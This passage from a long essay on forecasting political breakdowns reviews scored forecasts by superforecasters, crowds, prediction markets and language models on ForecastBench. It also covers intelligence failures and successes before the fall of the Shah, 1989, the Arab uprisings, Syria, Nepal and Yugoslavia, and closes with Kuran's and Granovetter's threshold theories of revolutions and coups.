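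Forecasters showed this skill mainly on ordinary political questions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, lists about 340 questions from the first three years, ranging from the price of oil to the choice of a new pope. Only two asked directly about a coup or the outbreak of a civil war. One asked whether Iraq would have a coup or an attempted coup before June 2012. The other asked whether a civil war would break out in Syria between 21 February and 1 April 2012, although the Oslo team dates the start of that war to 2011.

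More than thirty other questions asked whether a named leader would leave office, but an ordinary resignation would have counted for most of them. Scores also depended heavily on the deadlines. One question asked whether Mohamed Morsi would cease to be president of Egypt before April 2013, and the army overthrew him that July. Another asked whether Thailand's prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, would leave office before 1 May 2014. A court removed her six days after the deadline, and the coup came two weeks later. Forecasters who confidently answered "no" scored well on both questions, although both governments were close to falling.

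The tournament did include one sudden fall from power. On 5 February 2014 its organisers asked forecasters whether Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, would leave office by 10 May, and he fled Kyiv sixteen days later. Mass protests had been going on for more than two months when they asked, so whoever wrote the question had already identified the danger. Choosing which leader to ask about is a large part of forecasting a breakdown, but the tournament's scores did not measure it.

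Only two of the tournament's 340 questions were directly about coups or civil wars, so a forecaster could have been very bad at predicting these events and still have become a superforecaster. Two questions are also too few to show whether superforecasters as a group are good or bad at predicting them.

Professional intelligence analysts have forecast better than their reputation suggests. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with actual outcomes. The analysts distinguished well between what would happen and what would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, rather than the overconfidence in the example of the 100 leaders. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, which tested Dutch military analysts, cites this record in questioning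 the common view that analysts reason poorly.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* concludes that newer forecasting methods have outdone even highly trained analysts. That is compatible with Mandel and Barnes's result, since analysts can be accurate and still lose to a good crowd. But a high average over many forecasts is weak evidence about the few that might concern a coup. Underconfidence also matters for warnings, because a minister may ignore a risk of 40% but act on one of 70%.

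Intelligence agencies have adopted training methods and aids to improve their analysts' judgement, but have largely not tested them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies chose these methods on the authority of respected insiders, and that some may make analysis worse.

### Crowd forecasts of coups and falling regimes

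The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the RAND research institute, and its predecessors collected about 200,000 forecasts on geopolitics, technology and policy from some 3,400 people. The initiative repeatedly asked whether there would be a successful coup in Africa in the next six months.

The crowd put the probability of a successful coup in Africa at 57% in November 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*, 2024) and at 49% by the new year (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 2024). No coup succeeded in the six months after either forecast. The crowd's estimate had dropped to 28% by 12 October 2025, when an elite military unit seized power in Madagascar (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, 2025).

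| Crowd forecast | Probability | Successful coup within six months | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Start of January 2025 | 49% | No | 0.24 |
| October 2025 | 28% | Yes | 0.52 |

The crowd's probability fell as the eventual coup approached, while a simple extrapolation would have stayed higher. The question's background text lists nine successful African coups from 2020 to 2023, and none followed in 2024. That is an average of 0.9 every six months over the five years. If coups occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months would be 1 − e^−0.9, or about 59%. The crowd started close to this figure and probably lowered its estimate because two years had passed without a coup.

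Lowering the forecast may have been reasonable, since a long lull can mean that the risk has declined. Events with a 28% chance should happen fairly often, and three moments in one series are far too few to judge the crowd. The question also covered a whole continent. If the 28% had applied equally to 54 countries, each would have had a risk of about 0.6%, and forecasters did not have to judge whether Madagascar was in more danger than Botswana. This was much easier than forecasting the risk in Madagascar alone, which is what a diplomat there would have wanted to know.

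Prediction markets are another kind of crowd forecast. People bet money on an outcome, and the price works roughly as a probability. On 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 55% chance that the Iranian regime would fall by the end of 2027. By 8 June the figure was 13%, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026).

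This fall shows how quickly a market can absorb news, but it also suggests that the first price reflected the shock of the attack more than knowledge of the regime's strength. Nobody can fully score the forecast until the end of 2027. The forecast also did not test early warning, because the bombing had already made the danger obvious.

### How language models compare

Language models can read far more news than any volunteer forecaster and answer thousands of questions a day. An "AI superforecaster" is usually a general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains.

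The main public test of such systems is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes are still unknown, so the answers cannot have been in a model's training data. According to the research group Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases. One of these databases is ACLED, which records political violence and protest.

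In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected from the trend that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly sooner than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters, though not clearly better.

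Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects that the models were not competing against people forecasting at the same time. As its *Not So Fast* points out, the human scores come from a single round in 2024, and the statistical adjustment that links old and new questions becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

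The questions from prediction markets have a different problem, which is that forecasters are given the current market price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat that price. Most would have done better by copying it. Parity on these questions therefore partly reflects equal skill at using other people's forecasts, which would not help with a crisis that no market had noticed.

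*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews four other contests, held quarterly from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Professional forecasters beat AI systems in all four, and by a statistically significant margin in three. These results predate the parity on ForecastBench and do not contradict it. The review also cautions against relying on studies that test models on past events, because the answers can leak into the material a model reads. Hindsight similarly inflates the scores of statistical models tested on old data.

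Evidence on forecasting conflict is less encouraging. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave two language models 60 days of information on wars in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The models had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would be more than 30% above a recent two-week baseline. Deaths rose that much in 21% of the 310 cases. In the most successful method, the model first identified the cause of its uncertainty and then took a step suited to that cause, such as comparing sources that disagreed.

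Nemkova and Indukuri scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect score is 1. The table gives the results for one of the models, Llama 3.3, with precision calculated from F1 and recall. The last row gives the scores for predicting escalation every time.

| | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.28 | 39% | 22% |
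| Diagnosis followed by a matching step | 0.38 | 68% | 26% |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.35 | 100% | 21% |

The single forecast was hardly better than chance, since its predictions of escalation were right about as often as escalation occurred overall. The more elaborate method had a small advantage over always predicting escalation, but the margin of error is wide enough that it may have had none. Both language models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The results also concern wars already under way, not the outbreak of new ones.

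### The 20% forecast for Iran

*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, published in The Economist in May 2026, reported that the magazine had asked RAND to apply a new AI forecasting system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, to Iran. The system estimated a 20% probability that the regime would collapse or give way to another before 2027, which was higher than many experts would have estimated. It used no classified intelligence, and nobody had vetted the inputs or the result.

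RAND's own publication under that name, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, describes a rather different method, which combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND wrote it with Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus. In this method, a team imagines several futures and works out which developments would lead to each. It then looks for early signs of those developments and turns them into questions with clear answers, such as whether an event will happen by a given date. Human forecasters give probabilities, which the team uses to revise the scenarios.

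A summary released with the publication mentions neither Iran nor a computer model of regime collapse. RAND may have built an automated version of the method, since AI can already help to write the questions. But it is unclear from the published method how a machine produced the 20% figure, and The Economist gives no earlier forecasts to judge the system by. The figure is best treated as one unexplained estimate, and what happens in Iran by the end of the year will not settle whether it was a good one.

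Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist in the same article that his team finds three public conflict models useful once fighting has begun, but considers all models unreliable for the onset of new conflicts. This is one official's opinion, but it agrees with the poor results for hard onsets in the VIEWS competitions. Scognamillo also warned that a forecast of unrest could tempt a regime to crack down early. A crackdown could prevent or provoke the unrest, so the forecast itself could change the outcome.

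### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI have also been scored, and their clearest errors run in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of their shorter-term questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

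Both groups badly underestimated how well AI systems would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Good forecasters are sometimes surprised, but other results from the tournament suggest that this error was part of a pattern.

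Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts. These errors probably share one cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in the underlying models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors.

Benchmark scores can jump within a few weeks. When FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25%.

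Superforecasters may have done badly here because they start from how often similar things have happened and adjust that figure cautiously. This habit works well in politics, where most governments change slowly from one year to the next, but it fails when the rate of change is rising.

Some superforecasters seem to have adjusted their expectations of AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters on AI's progress and effects. In the round published in February 2026, superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI's ability to forecast. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems matched that benchmark five months after the round was published.

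To forecast an AI shock, a forecaster has to estimate how soon AI will be able to cause one and how likely a government is to fall if it does. The scored record suggests that many past forecasts expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. It offers almost no guidance on how likely a government is to fall, because none of the scored AI forecasts described here concerns unrest or the fall of a government.

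In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. More than half thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and about AI making inequality worse. Because respondents rated their concern instead of giving probabilities, these answers can't be scored against later events.

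To get forecasts of unrest that can be scored, a panel could ask for the chance of an onset of instability in a named country within two years if unemployment there passes a stated level, and the chance if it does not. The difference between the two answers would show how much extra risk the forecasters associate with mass job loss, and the forecast whose condition was met could be scored once the two years were over. Asking whether AI will cause an uprising would be harder to score, because people would dispute the cause.

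## Case studies: what forecasters said before six sudden breakdowns

Few scored forecasts are about the fall of a government, so much of the evidence on whether experts can predict one must come from individual cases. For some of these cases, governments have released both their analysts' assessments from the time and the inquiries they held afterwards.

Analysts sometimes gave no warning. More often, they knew that a country was at risk but could not say when it would break down, which was also the usual weakness of the statistical models. Occasionally they gave a clear warning, but officials did not believe it or did not act on it.

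### Iran, 1978–79

American officials at first believed that the Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was secure. Early in 1977, the State Department's intelligence bureau expected him to face few serious problems until at least the mid-1980s, according to Byrne's *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (2019). That November, analysts wrote in a weekly intelligence summary that he had an excellent chance of ruling into the next decade.

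Protests spread in Iran from January 1978. In August the US intelligence agencies drafted a joint estimate titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985", and on 27 September CIA officials told a Senate committee that the Shah would probably meet the challenge. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran* (1984), an internal review, the agencies did not consider until late November that he might fall. By then strikes were crippling the oilfields and the Shah had installed a military government. He left the country in mid-January 1979, and on 11 February Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric just back from long exile, took power.

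The CIA's own post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), gives the fullest explanation, though it dates the agency's change of mind slightly earlier, to the beginning of November. It found that two beliefs almost everyone shared had misled the agency's analysts: that the Shah would use force if things became really serious, and that the opposition would split. It also found that the analysts had not overlooked any large body of data.

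Almost nothing short of the collapse itself could disprove either belief. Whenever the Shah held back, analysts took his restraint as a sign that the unrest was not yet serious. If his opponents stayed united one month, they might still fall out the next. The unrest could therefore grow very large before anyone had reason to reconsider. The two beliefs also conflicted, because a crackdown would probably have driven the opposition together. Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts make sharp, explicit predictions, so that they would notice when events began to diverge from their beliefs.

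Analysts also knew little about the people who mattered most. US officials had few contacts outside the Iranian elite, and the CIA did not know what Khomeini was saying in the taped messages circulating in Iran. Throughout the crisis, the agency produced no paper that dealt mainly with whether the regime could be overthrown. In remarks that Takeyh cites, CIA director Stansfield Turner admitted that the agency had not forecast that an elderly exile would unite separate discontents in one national revolution.

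President Jimmy Carter blamed poor intelligence. A congressional panel thought policymakers shared the blame because they had shown so little interest in the opposition. One analyst told the panel that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran", according to UPI's *House panel spreads blame for spook goof* (1979). Devlin and Jervis found no evidence that analysts had distorted their judgements to suit US policy, but could not rule out a subtler influence.

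There had been some warnings. The notes to the panel's report, reproduced in CIE's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*, show that a daily summary in January 1978 described the Shah's Islamic opponents as stronger than at any time since 1963. By May another daily publication reported little room for compromise. But in September, after the Shah imposed martial law, both reported that he seemed to have regained his confidence. The closest thing to a dated warning was a State Department draft from the end of that month, which reported no immediate danger but considerable doubt about whether he could survive the next 18 to 24 months. Officials shelved the draft, and the Shah fell less than four months after it was written.

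Byrne suggests that many detailed embassy reports never reached senior officials, partly because diplomats sent them by low-priority channels. But better delivery might not have helped much. *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (Connelly, Hicks and colleagues, 2021) used computer analysis of the cables and found that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not at first stress how serious they were.

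Britain did no better. *The fall of the Shah and a missed moment* (2010) describes its official inquiry, by the diplomat Nicholas Browne, which found that the embassy in Tehran had overstated the Shah's popularity and known too little about Khomeini's followers. Browne's report also identified one government that had seen the danger, Israel's. According to The New Arab's *BBC report* (2021), the head of Israel's mission in Tehran was advising Israeli businessmen against long-term investments by 1974, and in March 1978 the ambassador warned the foreign minister that a revolution was close. The Israelis considered telling Washington but decided not to. The British ambassador gave businessmen similar advice about investment, yet assured his own government until a few months before the revolution that the regime was safe.

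Devlin and Jervis doubted that the pessimists were better analysts. They found that the two camps differed mainly in opinions of the Shah formed long before the protests. They suspected that the people who were right in 1978 had wrongly expected his fall several times before. The pessimists may not even have understood Iran better, because the regime could have been strong until the oil boom of the 1970s weakened it.

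### Eastern Europe, 1989

In May 1988 US intelligence agencies assessed the outlook for the Soviet Union's six European allies over the next three to five years. CIA's *Soviet Policy Toward Eastern Europe Under Gorbachev* (1988) sets out three extreme possibilities: a popular upheaval in Poland, Romania or Hungary; reform in Hungary or Poland that went far beyond what the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, intended; and open rejection of his reforms by hardliners in East Germany, Romania or elsewhere. The agencies considered an upheaval the most likely, and thought the chance of several upheavals at once was higher than it had been for more than 30 years. They saw a significant risk of widespread violence only in Romania.

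Fischer (1999) points out in *At Cold War's End* that all three possibilities came about within nineteen months. Fischer quotes a historian's summary that communist rule took ten years to end in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. Only Romania's revolution was bloody, and it ended with the execution of the country's ruler, Nicolae Ceausescu, on Christmas Day.

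Yet the same analysts, whose list of dangers was excellent, had wrongly concluded that the Soviet empire would not unravel in the next few years and that the Berlin Wall would stay. Their mistake was to assume that Gorbachev would send in troops as a last resort, though they recognized that he had stronger reasons than his predecessors not to. They therefore thought a crisis would almost certainly end in a crackdown, as crises had in 1956, 1968 and 1981.

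Better spying might not have corrected this assumption. An aide to the Soviet foreign minister later said the minister had ruled out force from his first day in office. Gorbachev, however, seems to have thought the question of using force would never arise, because East Europeans would welcome his reforms. If so, even a perfect source in his office could not have reported how he would respond to a collapse, because he did not expect one. The protesters may have been no better informed. The economist Timur Kuran later argued that many East Europeans had hidden their opposition so well that they did not know how many others shared it.

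Fischer, a historian on the CIA's staff, concludes that the agencies' estimates in these years often got the event right and the timing wrong. That is too kind to the 1988 estimate, because its analysts ruled out the main outcome for a period in which it occurred.

Analysts also had reasons to keep radical forecasts to themselves. In late 1988 Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief of Soviet analysis, told Congress that the agency had never really studied whether the Soviet Union might be heading for political transformation. He added that even if it had, it could not have published the study, and people "would have been calling for my head".

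By September 1989 the CIA's Soviet specialists were predicting growing crises and instability in the Soviet Union. Two months later the intelligence agencies jointly judged that the turmoil would probably remain manageable for the next two years. The CIA dissented because it saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would gradually lose control in that period. The Soviet Union dissolved just over two years later. According to Robert Gates, then the deputy national security adviser, pessimism like the CIA's led the White House to set up a secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse.

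### The Arab uprisings, 2010–11

In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. The protests that followed drove President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali from the country within a month and spread to Egypt, where President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. Civil wars then broke out in Libya and Syria.

British officials disagreed about whether the Arab Spring uprisings had been a surprise. A parliamentary inquiry accepted that nobody could reasonably have expected diplomats to predict them precisely. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Arab Spring report published*, it was more worried about reported cuts in staff and language skills, and about how completely the uprisings seemed to have caught the government off guard.

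The government replied in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *British Foreign Policy and the 'Arab Spring'* (2012) that the uprisings had not taken it completely by surprise. United Nations reports had documented the region's underlying problems for years. The Foreign Office had begun work on the growing causes of discontent in late 2009 and had a team dedicated to them by the end of 2010.

This defence is reasonable, but it shows only that officials knew the region was at risk. The same reports described problems across the Arab world, including in Jordan and Morocco, whose kings kept their thrones. Nobody could tell from the causes of discontent which ruler would fall, let alone in which month. Lord Malloch-Brown, a former Foreign Office minister, said that the department had misread countries such as Tunisia as "authoritarian but stable" (HuffPost, in *Lord Malloch-Brown Attacks Foreign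 Office For Not Forseeing Arab Spring*). The task force's model was wrong in much the same way, because it rated autocracies as the safest regimes, other things being equal.

The reply also casts doubt on one of the main lessons from Iran, that diplomats need to meet more people outside the elite. The Foreign Office said it had acted on Browne's report over the previous thirty years. In 2010 its political officers in Egypt had travelled to at least six places outside the capital. In November of that year, weeks before the uprisings began, every British embassy in the region had reported on local social media. These wider contacts did not produce a warning, though they may well be worth having for other reasons.

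The heads of Britain's MI6 and GCHQ told a parliamentary committee that focusing on al-Qaida-linked terrorism and Iran's nuclear programme had limited their coverage of parts of the region, AP's *Panel* reports. The United States had likewise given low priority to Iran's internal politics before 1978. Agencies watch the places where they already expect trouble, so they have the least information about places where they don't expect it.

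### Syria in 2024 and Nepal in 2025

The CIA cleared its post-mortem on Iran for release only in 2010, so similar documents on the most recent breakdowns may stay secret for decades. For now, the best clue to what governments' analysts believed is how those governments acted in public. This clue is imperfect because a government may work with a ruler it expects to fall.

Many governments behaved as if Bashar al-Assad had won Syria's civil war. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, and in July 2024 Italy named an ambassador to Damascus. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from their enclave in the north-west. They captured Aleppo within days. As they advanced south, government soldiers abandoned one city after another, and on 8 December Assad fled to Russia.

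Rating Syria as high-risk would not have helped predict when Assad would fall, because the country had been high-risk every year since 2011. By the task force's rules, his fall would count as an irregular leadership change, not a new onset of instability, because the war that began in 2011 had never ended. Forecasts of conflict deaths are also a poor guide to regime collapse. A regime can fall because its soldiers stop fighting, and then fewer people die than in a long siege.

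Some of the warning signs were public. Russia, whose air force had helped save Assad in 2015, was committed to its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. A careful analyst could have concluded that Assad was more vulnerable than he had been for years. It was much harder to know whether his army would fight. In Iran, the CIA had judged the army's loyalty correctly, and the soldiers stayed obedient until the Shah seemed about to leave.

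Nepal's government fell even faster. On 4 September 2025 it blocked 26 social media platforms, which angered young people already campaigning against corruption. On 8 September police fired on protesters in Kathmandu and elsewhere, killing 19. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

Nepal had had more than a dozen governments since it abolished its monarchy in 2008, so it was easy to predict that Oli would lose office before long, but harder to predict that a crowd would drive him out. Protesters had already overthrown leaders nearby, in Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. A model that gave weight to contagion between neighbours, as the Duke University team's did, might have produced a higher estimate for Nepal, though nothing in those earlier cases indicated that Oli would fall in September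 2025.

The table compares how long the final crisis lasted in the countries where its start is easiest to date.

| Country | First major protest or attack | Leader gone | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 9 January 1978 | 16 January 1979 | 372 |
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | 14 January 2011 | 28 |
| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | 11 February 2011 | 17 |
| Syria | 27 November 2024 | 8 December 2024 | 11 |
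| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 1 |

The crises unfolded at different speeds, which matters for the design of early-warning systems. A system with monthly updates, like the Duke team's, could have revised its estimate for Iran a dozen times while the crisis grew. In Nepal, the government would have fallen before the next update. Five selected cases can't show that governments now fall faster than they used to, and Czechoslovakia's communists fell in only ten days in 1989.

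The risk can also spread to another country before forecasters update their estimates. Sixteen days after Oli resigned, young people in Madagascar began their own protests over cuts to water and electricity. A coup followed in October, though RAND's crowd of forecasters had thought one unlikely.

### A good warning: Yugoslavia, 1990

In October 1990 the US intelligence agencies forecast, without dissent, that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and probably dissolve within two. They expected the break-up to be violent and thought the United States could do little to prevent it. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later, and the federation was gone by the spring of 1992. Well over 100,000 people died in the wars that followed.

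*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) examines how the estimate came about and why it had so little effect. The United States had good sources in Yugoslavia because the two countries had been close since Yugoslavia split with Moscow in 1948, and US agencies had been writing estimates on whether the federation would hold together for four decades. In Iran, they had lacked the contacts and the habit of asking whether the state might fail.

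Even so, the Yugoslav estimate nearly failed as the Iranian one had. Its first draft concluded that the country would muddle through because the Yugoslavs, especially their army officers, would not allow something as terrible as a collapse. Marten van Heuven, the official in charge, had just visited Belgrade and no longer thought that the army or the Communist Party could hold the country together. He rejected the draft, though it was plausible, and gave the job to someone else. Much of the credit for the final estimate, one of the best political forecasts on record, therefore belongs to him.

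The details were less accurate. The analysts expected the fighting to begin in Kosovo, but the revolt they feared there did not break out, and they paid too little attention to Bosnia. They also called a full-scale war between the republics "unlikely", according to *U.S. report predicted Yugoslavia's bloody demise*. Anyone using the estimate to decide where to send peacekeepers would have wrongly looked first to Kosovo.

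Treverton and Miles give several reasons why senior officials did not act. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August, and the Soviet Union was in crisis. Some of the most senior officials, including Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger, knew Yugoslavia well and may have been reluctant to accept that it was finished. This last reason does not fit Eagleburger very well, because he had returned from a visit in February 1990 with a grim assessment. His assessment led a White House official to ask that US embassies warn European governments, but according to Warren Zimmermann, the US ambassador in Belgrade, the warning was met with indifference.

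A more convincing reason is that the estimate gave officials no policy options. James Dobbins, a senior State Department official, said that such a paper might as well go straight to the outbox. Van Heuven replied that proposing policies was not the job of an estimate, and that the agencies would probably not have been unanimous if it had tried to. Zimmermann worried that a formal prediction of collapse would discourage efforts to prevent one and so help to bring it about.

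Several officials later said that the estimate had told them nothing they did not already know, but van Heuven recalled that policymakers dismissed it as overblown at the time. Hindsight can therefore distort the memories of people who received a warning as well as the judgement of those who review it.

### Breakdowns that never came

All of these cases, including Yugoslavia, ended in a breakdown. Devlin and Jervis warned that post-mortems generally share this flaw, because governments usually order them only after an unwelcome surprise. They therefore make complacency look like the typical error. Analysts may just as often expect a government to fall when it survives, but hardly anyone investigates those mistakes.

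The declassified estimates contain some false alarms. Although US analysts underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would break up, some also predicted widespread famine and civil war there, and Fischer notes that these direst forecasts were wrong. Analysts also wrongly expected a revolt in Kosovo in 1990. Both errors come from a period when the agencies were unusually alert to collapse, so greater alertness probably leads to more false alarms.

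To judge how well a warning sign predicts breakdowns, we need to know how often it appears when no breakdown follows. Many rulers have been depressed and indecisive and stayed in power, so reports that the Shah was both are weaker evidence than they now seem. Suppose that mass protests and a hesitant ruler precede 90% of breakdowns, but also occur together in 30% of the years in which countries stay stable. At the task force's base rate of 1.9% a year, a country with both signs would have about a 5.5% chance of an onset. Investigators who looked only at breakdowns would find both signs in 90% of cases and could easily conclude that analysts should have known.

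## Theory: why the timing of a breakdown may resist forecasting

Better sources or models might have prevented some of the failures described so far. But several theorists argue that the date of a revolution or coup is hard to predict even with excellent information, because it depends on what many people expect one another to do.

### Revolutions and hidden opposition

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) set out to explain why revolutions that look inevitable in hindsight surprised even the people who led them. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see a great upheaval in Russia. The tsar fell a few weeks later. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates privately that the Shah would put down the unrest. That December, his aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in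 France ran out in April. Khomeini knew the Iranian opposition better than any foreign intelligence agency did, so a lack of spies cannot fully explain the surprise.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, meaning that people hide their real political views in public because showing them is risky. When the Shah founded an official party in the mid-1970s, most prominent Iranians hurried to join it, although many privately resented having to. As long as people hide their views, nobody can tell how many others would welcome a change.

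In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x*, which runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). Let *S* be the share of society that publicly backs the opposition, with influential people such as army officers counting for more. A person sides openly with the opposition if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* and *f* are the social rewards of being a known supporter of the opposition or of the government, and each grows with that side's following. *N* is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to one's private one. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so someone who keeps quiet when 10% of people openly oppose the government may speak up when 30% do. The share at which a person switches is their threshold. Kuran leaves the benefits of living under a new regime out of the formula because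 one person's choice hardly affects whether it comes about, so hatred of the government is not enough to make anyone protest.

### A protest of one or a protest of ten

Suppose each person in a town joins a protest once a certain number of others, the person's threshold, have joined. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on the exact spread of these thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) retells his example, which uses 100 people, though ten are enough to illustrate it.

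| | Thresholds | Average | Protesters at first | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Town B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |

In Town A, the person with a threshold of 0 goes out to protest alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one protester and joins, which brings out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are in the square. In Town B, the second person needs to see two protesters instead of one. Only one is there, so nobody else joins.

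A forecaster who studied both towns the day before would find the same income, the same kind of government and no protests. Even a survey of everyone's willingness to protest would give almost the same average in each. On the first morning, each town has a single protester. The towns differ only in one person's threshold, which that person may not know until the protest begins.

Raising any one person's threshold by one in Town A stops the protest before everyone joins. If that person's threshold was 5, the protest stops at five people, and if it was 8, it stops at eight. The ten possible changes produce protests of ten different sizes, from zero to nine people, even though the average threshold is 4.6 in every case.

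Kuran makes a similar comparison between three societies in which public opposition is zero. In the first, no shock could start a revolution. In the second, a bandwagon would form only if people believed that more than half of society backed the opposition. In the third, a belief that 20% backed it would be enough, and everyone would then join. The third society is close to revolution but looks as calm as the first.

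The event that starts the bandwagon can also mislead forecasters because it may look like an improvement. Shortly before the revolution, the Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public. Kuran argues that such concessions make opposition safer, which reveals how common it is. After a revolution, people who had kept quiet say how much they hated the old regime, and some exaggerate. Historians then have plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could have collected beforehand.

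Kuran later argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) that such shocks will keep coming. His cases cannot show how often, because he deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody had expected. He accepted that other great changes come gradually. His account is also easy to apply after a collapse, which can itself be taken as proof that opposition was hidden. It would be more convincing if someone measured hidden opposition before a collapse.

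*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turns the theory into a computer simulation. With some refinements, the simulation produced cascades that were rare but large, as in real politics. This shows that the theory is coherent, but many other models could also produce rare, large events.

Macy and Evtushenko found a reason to doubt that tiny differences matter so much. Granovetter had assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let people waver, so that someone with threshold *T* joins with probability

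1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *T* and *L*, the share already protesting, are percentages of the group, and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, one of the values they used, a person who needs to see 2% of the group protesting will join 45% of the time when only 1% are. Somebody soon bridges the gap that stopped Town B. In their simulations, most of the unpredictability disappeared, and the outcome depended more on how strongly the group wanted to act.

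This is a serious objection to applying the ten-person example to a real country, since real people do waver, but it is less help in predicting when a protest will start. Macy and Evtushenko also found that chance can start a protest in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and they suggest that this may explain surprises such as the Arab uprisings. A forecaster who knew what people privately wanted could then say that a protest was likely eventually, but could not predict when the accident that started it would happen.

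### Coups

Kuran's definition of revolution excludes coups, but officers deciding whether to join one face a similar problem. For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that officers mostly try to join the side they expect other officers to join. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their own political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017).

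Suppose an officer would lose nine times as much by backing a failed coup as they would gain by backing a successful one. The officer should then join only if the chance of success is above 90%. But that chance depends on how many others join, and they are making the same calculation. The same army, with the same grievances, could therefore stay in its barracks or overthrow the president, depending on whether its officers expect each other to join. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) shows that once a regime has survived a challenge, officers may hold back however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do so.

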